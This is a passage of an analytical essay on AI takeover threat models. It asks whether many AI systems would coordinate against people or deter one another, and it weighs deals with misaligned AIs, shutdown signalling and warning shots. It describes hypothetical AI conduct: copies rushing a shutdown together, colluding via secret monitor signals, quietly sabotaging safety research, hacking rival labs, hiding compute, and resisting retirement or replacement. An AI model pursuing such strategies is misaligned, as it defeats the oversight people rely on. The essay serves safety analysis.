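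A threat must also target something the system values. AI systems have no cities or civilians to threaten, so Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a list of penalties for acts of war. The list might, for example, match each human city with a cluster of AI computers. Salib and Goldstein suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI systems much more than people. They add that even an unreliable off-switch would make an attack riskier. But a system that wants only to protect its own reward signal may not care about chip production. Wrecking the chip industry would also punish every system that needs chips for what one of them did.

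### Six bullets and a mob of twenty

Goldstein takes from Schelling the example of a man with six bullets who faces a mob of twenty. The man will shoot whoever steps forward first, so everyone waits for somebody else. He is safe only while nobody in the mob can count on the others to follow. If all twenty rush him together, he can hit at most six, so each attacker has at most a 30% chance of being shot, and the mob wins.

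A gunman with six bullets facing a mob could improve his position by announcing that he will always shoot the tallest attackers first. The six tallest would face certain death, so they would stay back. The next six would then be the tallest of those still willing to attack, so they would stay back too, and so on through the whole mob. To overcome him, the mob would need six people willing to die as well as an agreed moment to rush. Copies of an AI model that share a goal and do not care which of them survives could supply those volunteers.

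A single command may switch off every instance of a model in a company's data centres, whereas someone shooting human attackers has to stop them one at a time. If the twenty attackers are instances of three models, three commands might be enough. But instances of the same model are also more likely to attack at the same moment, and a command cannot reach copies that have already escaped.

### Separate deals

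Lukas Finnveden, who studies cooperation with misaligned AI, advises companies never to threaten or punish AI systems, because he fears this would lead down "a very dark road". In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), he argues for paying them instead, and sees the differences among their goals as a strong reason to think payment could work. If people and AI systems were two united sides, each wanting as many resources as possible, one side's gain would be the other's loss, and they would have nothing to trade. But a system whose fellow plotters have different goals can expect them to take much of the gains from victory, so people can win it over with a smaller offer.

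In the two-system example, suppose people give an abstaining system an extra 500 for exposing a system that strikes. If *p* is the probability that the other system joins, joining is still worth 2,500 × *p*, but abstaining is now worth 1,500 + 500 × *p*. A system joins only if *p* is above 0.75, compared with 0.6 without the reward. With a reward of 1,000, even a system that is certain the other system will join gets 2,500 either way, so joining is never better than abstaining. People would owe the reward only if a system struck, so if the offer were large enough to prevent every strike, they might never have to provide it.

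The plotters could try to outbid people by promising a potential informer a bigger share, but every member of the plot is a potential informer. If people offer a reward of 1,000, both systems would need more than 2,500 each to stay loyal, and the whole victory is worth only 5,000. If more systems divide the same totals equally, and one report is enough to stop the strike, the necessary reward is 2,000 divided by the number of systems, which is 200 for ten systems and 100 for twenty.

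This does not work for copies that share a goal, because each copy gets the full value of a victory. The reward would have to be 2,000 regardless of the number of copies, and people would have to give it in a form that served the goal. The offer also loses its appeal if the plotters can still win after being reported, because the informer would then be on the losing side.

Finnveden also estimates how much offers might improve the odds that at least one kind of AI cooperates with people. If there are three kinds, each with an independent 20% chance of cooperating, the chance that at least one does is 49%. If offers raised each kind's chance to 35%, that figure would rise to 73%. If there were ten kinds and each already had a 50% chance, at least one would almost certainly cooperate anyway, so offers would add little. Finnveden roughly estimates that if a leading company promised 10% of its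 equity to AI systems, the risk of an AI takeover would fall by about 0.14 percentage points. He warns against taking the figure at face value, but thinks it is large enough to justify more work.

### Would an AI system believe the offer?

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) focuses on misaligned systems that have at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system expects a more capable model to replace it. It can help people, or it can help its successors, as GPT-6 does in Carlsmith's example. In competing for its help, people have an advantage over its successors because they already exist and can negotiate openly.

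Under Redwood's proposal, a company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In return, the AI might stop sabotaging safety research or reveal the secret signals that models use to collude when one monitors another, so a single deal could expose many colluding models.

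The AI has good reasons to doubt the offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers largely control what the systems see and believe. Testing systems with fake opportunities to rebel makes them distrust real invitations to join a plot, but it also makes them distrust real rewards for informing on one. If a system in the two-system example thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will deliver the 1,000 they promise, the offer deters it no more than a guaranteed 500 would.

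In a more extreme example from Finnveden, people promise a united AI side half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that they will keep the promise, and the AI halves the offer's value again because it cannot trust its evidence, the offer is worth 12.5% of the total. This might dissuade the AI from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not from one with good odds.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Finnveden discusses when developers should avoid lying to AI systems so that the developers' promises are credible. Forethought's draft policy develops the idea. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends payments that the AI can verify soon and that people cannot take back. It also argues that an AI doing research inside an AI company would know roughly how hard it is to fake evidence of a deal. But developers can already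 implant some false beliefs in models with moderate effort, so the *Taxonomy* suggests halting some research on such methods. Halting it could weaken safety tests, which may depend on convincing a model that a false situation is real.

Promises about the distant future also require someone with the authority to make them, and one reader of the *Taxonomy* objected that technology companies are not authorised to negotiate for their governments, let alone for humanity. A system that wants a quiet data centre or some computing time now is easier to bargain with than one that wants a share of the next century's resources.

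### Would people believe the informer?

If people paid 500 for any accusation, systems would have a reason to accuse innocent rivals. Two copies of a model could also arrange for one to stage an attack and the other to report it for the reward. People should therefore pay only for evidence they can check.

Finnveden suggests that good evidence could include an innocent-looking prompt that reliably makes other copies of the informer's model behave badly, which developers could test immediately. But a commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* warned that an AI might be unable to prove its misalignment to sceptics, and suggested paying something for an admission and more for compelling proof. A promise not to join a takeover is much harder to verify.

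People might also refuse to make a deal that an AI would accept. The *Taxonomy* considers an early AI that would help people stop a later one, but whose goals are much worse for people than the later AI's. Rewarding the early AI could reduce the chance of a takeover but give power to the AI with the worse goals. A later AI might also have already offered the early AI better terms.

### Contracts, property and the right to sue

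Salib and Goldstein want courts to enforce ordinary bargains with AI systems, such as an AI's agreement to design a vaccine in return for computing power. A contract in which people and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no courts left, or nobody to sue. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue in tort for harm done to it. Without these rights, people could extract better terms by threatening to damage it.

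In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful surprise attack, so peace becomes the better choice as long as the other side also chooses it, but mutual attack remains a stable outcome. They propose granting AI systems rights early, while people could still exploit them safely, because giving up that advantage would show that people were serious about cooperating.

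The model ignores discounting, which gives future gains less weight. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total gain never exceeds 3,000, however long trade continues. Larger gains from each exchange would solve the problem, but people would need to keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay useful for a long time, even if AI systems become better at every task, because the AI systems' time would be worth more on other tasks.

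They reject the simpler idea of giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted. Unlike trade, which makes both sides richer, that right would benefit AI systems at people's expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw it.

Private rights would make it easier to deter AI systems individually. A system with property has something of its own to lose, so courts could match the penalty to the offence by fining it or barring it from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein would set penalties by how much a violation helped an AI become impossible to control, even if it had done no harm yet.

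However, property would also help AI systems organise. Goldstein describes how they might form a government by pooling money, then setting up mutual protection schemes and police forces, and eventually taxing one another. Each step would be easier with secure bank accounts.

Salib and Goldstein argue that early rights would not trap people, because if some AI systems tried to take over, people would probably unite and override the rights of AI systems. This may well be true, but it creates another difficulty. A peaceful system would have reason to expect that it could lose everything if another system attacked, as in the two-system example when people destroyed both systems and the required confidence fell to 38%.

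### What one shutdown tells the others

When people shut down one AI system, the others will try to work out whether they are next. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that people plan to eliminate every AI system, and an 80% chance that people plan to remove only offenders but would mistakenly remove any given innocent system 10% of the time. If people shut down a proven offender, the others learn nothing about the plan, since people would have done this in either case. If people shut down a system that the others believe is innocent, their estimate of the chance of a general attack rises from 20% to 71%.

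An unexplained shutdown could set off the strike it was supposed to prevent. If two equal systems remain, with the usual payoffs, the confidence each needs in the other falls from 57% to 40%, and the 50% rule from the theory of global games switches from favouring peace to favouring attack.

The reason for a shutdown also matters. If people pre-emptively shut down a system that was about to attack, the others can still stay safe by behaving well. But a preventive shutdown of a system that had merely become too capable gives the others reason to think that good behaviour will not protect them once they improve. Retiring models for ordinary commercial reasons could have the same effect. A reader of Finnveden's notes proposed keeping every retired model and running it from time to time, but another replied that an AI in a vault can't pursue its goals any more than a deleted one can.

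Acting against only the offending system requires proof of its offence that the other systems can see and believe. Publishing that proof may reveal how people caught the offender and help the next one avoid detection. People may be justified in shutting down every instance of the offender's model, but the case for shutting down a rival developer's model is much weaker unless there is evidence that it has the same fault.

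A general shutdown avoids the need to identify the culprit, and may be the only safe response if people have no idea how many systems are involved. But it has to work almost completely. If people try to shut down ten systems, with an independent 95% chance of success for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one survives. Any survivors would share an enemy, even if they had nothing in common before, and would have no reason to hold back. A general shutdown would also remove systems that might have warned or defended people, and perhaps disrupt hospitals and power grids that depended on AI.

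### Keeping AI systems apart

Goldstein proposes building AI systems on varied architectures to make it harder for them to act together. But architecture may be the wrong thing to vary, since models with different architectures already make many of the same mistakes. Redwood Research suggests that developers change major parts of training, such as the data, so that successive models are less likely to share a misaligned goal.

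With diverse designs, developers would have to test and monitor more kinds of system, and might have to give up methods they understand. If testing misses a dangerous flaw in 5% of designs, and the flaws are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five designs is dangerous. With a single design the chance is 5%, but then every system has the flaw. Diversity therefore makes it more likely that at least one system is dangerous but much less likely that all of them are, which is worthwhile only if people can contain one dangerous system.

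It also conflicts with Goldstein's other advice. He wants AI systems to resemble people in structure and analyse information as people do, to prevent misunderstandings and create shared limits on war, but this would also make the systems resemble one another.

His other suggestion is to give each AI system a strong national identity within a human state, perhaps with some political and legal rights, so that it identifies with that state rather than a new AI government. This would help with attribution, because people could hold a government responsible for each system. But that government might protect its own AI systems from a shutdown that other countries thought necessary. Loyal systems might also fight for their countries, turning wars between states into wars between AI systems. And if the systems were only pretending to be loyal, people would have given political influence to systems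 that were waiting to betray them.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Goldstein considers giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that any war could focus on its borders. This would give them the common home that national ties are supposed to make unattractive.

Even if people kept AI systems from coordinating, the systems might still fight them. Goldstein notes that most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war casualties, and that poorly coordinated AI systems could wage something like a guerrilla war. States with weak institutions would be the most vulnerable, and a successful revolt in one could create an AI state that later fought others. Small, scattered attacks would also be hard to trace. A government that could not tell which systems were responsible might shut them all down, which would give them a shared reason to fight back.

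## Do more AI systems make a decisive strike less likely?

Having more AI systems means more possible attackers, which raises the chance that one of them attempts a decisive strike. It may also mean more defenders, which would make each attempt less likely to succeed.

### Attempts and successes

The figures in this table are invented, and only show how the two probabilities combine:

| | At least one attempt | Success per attempt | Risk of a decisive strike |
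|---|---|---|---|
| **One system** | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| **Ten independent systems, no checks** | 65% | 50% | 40% |
| **Ten independent systems, strong checks** | 65% | 5% | 5% |
| **Ten systems that always act together** | 10% | 90% | 9% |

If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of attacking, the chance that none attacks is only 35% (0.9<sup>10</sup>). If each of *n* independent systems attacks with probability *a*, and each attack succeeds with probability *s*, the risk of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − *as*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a single system's attack would succeed 50% of the time, ten systems are safer than one only if *s* falls below about 5%.

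If the ten systems share a flaw and always decide alike, the chance of an attempt falls back to 10%, but any attempt would involve all ten, leaving none to resist. Independent decisions therefore make an attempt more likely and are also the reason to expect any defence against one.

People may not know beforehand whether the systems would act independently. Suppose excellent checks hold the chance of success to 2%, so that ten independent systems carry a risk of about 2%. If there is a 43% chance that the systems would act together, the overall risk is back to 5%, the same as with one system.

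### How far ahead is the leader?

More AI systems make a decisive strike less likely only if some are strong enough to restrain the leading one. If no rival could stop the leader or win a war of its own, adding nine rivals leaves the risk at 5%, the same as with the leader alone.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that an AI could turn a head start into lasting dominance by improving itself only if its capabilities doubled in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. With a six-month lead, an AI that doubles its capabilities every six months is twice as capable as its nearest rival, while one that doubles them every month is 64 times as capable. The essay tentatively argues against expecting a runaway lead, because training a successor commonly takes three to six months, new chips and power supplies take longer, and the returns on research seem to diminish. But it also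 says an AI might learn new skills without retraining, or rewrite the software around its model much faster than it could train a successor.

The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. *AI Monotheism* predicts that hacking would be the quickest way, since an AI that hacked a rival laboratory could delete its models or quietly corrupt their training. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long. If no quick method works, the essay predicts that weaker systems will form coalitions against the leader, as players do in strategy games such as Civilization.

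In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of attack and defence, the time systems take to become powerful makes no difference, because it delays leader and follower equally. Fast self-improvement can still matter, because a leader that improves quickly can also prepare its attack quickly, and a shorter attack time does make a difference in the model.

Researchers disagree about how far defenders can safely lag behind the strongest AI system. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI systems take over the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied that defensive technology could make this much harder. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI could prepare against any particular weapon. But he thought defenders six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger system could think of something they had missed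 or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier. In the same discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag seemed fine, since building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years.

They could both be right about different attacks. A hacking campaign against rival laboratories might take less than six months, but a takeover that needed factories and robots would take longer. However, Kokotajlo also expects that the extra work of aligning an AI would delay a company by more than three months, so friendly systems would tend to lag behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a tenth of many surviving systems might share human values, but this is less reassuring if those systems are also the weakest.

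A small lead also gives people more than one try at aligning AI. If the first powerful AI can't dominate everyone, its developers can study its faults and correct them in the next one, rather than having to align it correctly without practice. *AI Monotheism* points out that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its precursors, whereas trial and error on earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well.

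### Weak systems in a hurry

The blogger titotal argues that rivalry could force misaligned systems to attack before they are ready. An AI that wants to fill the universe with red paperclips and one that wants blue paperclips cannot both succeed, so every new system threatens all the existing ones. While a system waits to grow stronger, more rivals can appear.

In titotal's simple model, a system's chance of final victory is *P*/*N*, where *P* is its chance of defeating humanity if it attacks now and *N* is the number of equally strong AI systems, including itself, that would then fight over the winnings. Suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year, while *N* starts at 1 and grows by half every year. The chance of final victory then rises to about 7% in the seventh year, when *P* reaches 100%. After that, waiting lowers the chance by adding rivals. The system might attack sooner if it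 had a plan that would be ready in three years and had a 50% chance of defeating humanity. That plan would give it a 15% chance of final victory, which is better than waiting more than six years until it is certain to defeat humanity.

If the growth rates are swapped, so that *N* doubles every year and *P* grows by half, the chance of final victory starts at 1%, drops to 0.75% after a year, and keeps falling. The system should attack immediately, although it will almost certainly lose. It should also attack immediately if *P* starts at 10% or 0.1%. A system that improves slowly is therefore more likely to attack early than one that improves fast.

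If this is right, people would see a series of failed attacks, along with AI systems sabotaging their replacements and informing on one another. Titotal finds it extremely unlikely that life would go on as usual until a sudden takeover. But the argument assumes that no system has a large lead. An AI that could overpower everyone within months would have little to fear from rivals that did not exist yet.

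The model also leaves out what a system loses by failing. Suppose final victory is worth 100 to the system, a quiet existence under human control is worth 2, and a failed attack is worth 0. An attack with a 1% chance of final victory is then worth 1, so the system should hold back no matter how fast its rivals multiply. Titotal's desperate attackers must either want something so vast that anything people would let them have is worth almost nothing to them, or expect people to delete them anyway.

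### Strike, wait or help the successor

Developers replace AI models often, so many systems could be in that second position. Titotal imagines a developer adjusting an AI that wants red paperclips and accidentally producing a version that wants blue ones. The old version then has to stop the new one before it is too late.

A fictional model in Redwood Research's essay on deals faces the same threat but never attempts a takeover, so nobody sees a failed attack. It finds security holes in its data centre, but none leads to a plan with a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of getting caught. Instead, it quietly sabotages research that might expose it, and some months later its successor takes over.

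Like GPT-6 in Carlsmith's example, such a model could hope that its successor will share its goals or reward it for its help. It could also interfere with the successor's training, perhaps to make the successor loyal to it. Redwood Research doubts that this would generally work, because the model would have to succeed in secret where its developer had failed.

An old model's choice between striking and helping its successor depends mostly on how similar their goals are. If a strike has a 0.5% chance of success and the successor has a 20% chance of taking over, helping is better when the old model thinks there is more than a 2.5% chance that the successor would serve the old model's goals. An old model that cares only about its own survival may gain nothing from the successor's victory, and would then have to choose between an attack that is unlikely to succeed and a deal with people.

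AI systems are more likely to launch early, hopeless attacks if their successors will have different goals, and more likely to choose quiet sabotage if their successors will have similar ones. The absence of failed attacks is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that AI systems are content, or that they expect their successors to complete what they have begun.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also had little to lose, but their goal was to pass a test. A model seeking power might wait longer before acting.

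### What a failed attack is worth

Early failures could greatly reduce the risk of a successful attack if people responded well to them. Suppose ten systems are all certain to attack, one after another, and each has a 5% chance of success. If nobody learns from the failures, the chance that one of the systems eventually succeeds is 40%. If the first failure leads people to stop all the others, the risk is only 5%. The benefit is smaller when attacks are rare. If each system has only a 10% chance of attacking, as assumed earlier, the same response reduces the risk from 4.9% to 3.3%, because there is usually no second attack to prevent.

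A failed attack can serve as a warning only if the attacker can frighten people but not defeat them. That range of ability need not be narrow, since plenty of humans could kill many people without being able to take over a country. Having many AI systems also makes a failed attack more likely, because the first to strike will tend to be the one that most overestimates its chances. But people may then dismiss the attack as an incompetent system's mistake.

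Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent attacker would not give people a second chance, so any warning will come from a much weaker AI, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, developers might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI developers unfavourably with NASA, whose engineers could work out the probable causes of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 and redesign the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

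*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, lists the conditions a warning must meet to bring about effective restrictions. It must come in time and be sudden, shocking and surprising. People must see AI as the cause and turn against further development, and somebody must have a suitable policy ready. An AI-designed virus might fail as a warning because nobody could trace its origin and doctors would want AI to help them fight it. A cyberattack on a power grid or water supply would be easier to connect with AI, but might mainly persuade people to buy more AI for defence. The essay concludes that a warning that produces an adequate response may never come. However, it mostly analyses human misuse and military technology, and leaves AI systems that escape control for later research. After an attack by a rogue AI, it would be harder to call for more of the same AI.

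Others are more optimistic. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that incidents make pauses and compulsory oversight easier to discuss, because governments can respond to an actual failure rather than a hypothetical one. *Warning shots*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that less harmful incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, can be enough. It adds that AI also threatens politicians, so they may take it as seriously as a possible war.

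The events of 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. OpenAI halted development of its models in July after the Hugging Face attack. It did so again in September after its agents behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown. President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers, but said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." Incidents that killed nobody therefore changed what a leading developer did, but temporary pauses at one company fall far short of a response that stops every later attacker.

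### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He uses Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computing power needed to train and run a human-level AI. Training takes so much more than running that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

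Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Misaligned systems could behave well in the meantime. Their main weakness would be that people could attack or switch off their data centres, so they would need servers that people could not easily reach. They might get human allies to buy property for them, or secretly use a company's computers while making them look busy with ordinary work. In his view, a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if AI systems everywhere were willing to coordinate against people, because the systems' total strength would then be what mattered.

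This argument holds even if no system has a lead. If anything, a joint attack is more dangerous when many systems are about equally capable, because each can contribute more. But Karnofsky assumes that the systems coordinate, to show what would follow if they did. He gives a reason to believe the 90% chance of success in the table's bottom row, but doesn't estimate how likely the systems are to act together.

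The number of copies is also a poor guide to the number of independent decisions. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three top models. He counted this as "basically 10 minds". Copies that share a goal could make up Karnofsky's army while adding almost no checks on it.

Even ten may be an overcount if similar training has given the models a shared flaw. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, abramdemski objected that those same systems would produce the defensive technology Buterin counts on, and that they could fail to produce the crucial parts or produce bad ones.

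Davidson thought people might notice this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good idea. Kokotajlo was doubtful, because experts rarely agree on what an organisation should obviously do, so a gap in the AI's list would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Davidson's test would work best if the company already distrusted its AI, but in Kokotajlo's scenario the company's leaders trust the AI.

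Finnveden, who also took part, expects that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably coordinate and divide the gains, though he agrees this is not certain. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead. Finnveden replied that AI systems might well handle their deals badly at first, but that developers would keep making them smarter until they handled them well. If so, checks that work among one generation of systems may not work among the next.

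### Losing control without an attack

Even if a decisive strike became less likely, people could lose control in other ways. Kokotajlo suggests a misaligned AI could get rid of its rivals by arranging a merger between companies, or by helping its owner sell better products and drive competitors out of business. The number of systems would shrink without a fight, and people might welcome each step.

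People could also lose control even if many AI systems survived. *AI Monotheism* describes how competition might favour systems that care less about people. Suppose two systems start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles in size each year. The other spends a tenth of its yearly gains on helping people, so it grows by 90%. After ten years the friendlier system has 37% of their combined resources, and after 50 years it has 7%. Neither has attacked the other or broken a promise. AI systems might also change their opinions as they learn from one another, and gradually drift away from human values.

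These dangers do not depend on any system having a large lead. They may even be worse among many small competitors, because they have no obvious leader to unite against. This complicates the argument in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that rule by a single power has historically coincided with totalitarianism and severe abuses, while institutions with several centres of power have been more resilient. That history is a good reason to fear a single dominant AI. But past rulers needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, and competing AI systems might not.

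People could remove the friendlier system's disadvantage by requiring every system to spend the same share of its resources on human needs, but they would need an authority strong enough to enforce the rule on even the largest system. *AI Monotheism* notes a related difficulty with security measures, since those that stop a misaligned AI from disabling its competitors also stop an aligned AI from disabling misaligned ones.
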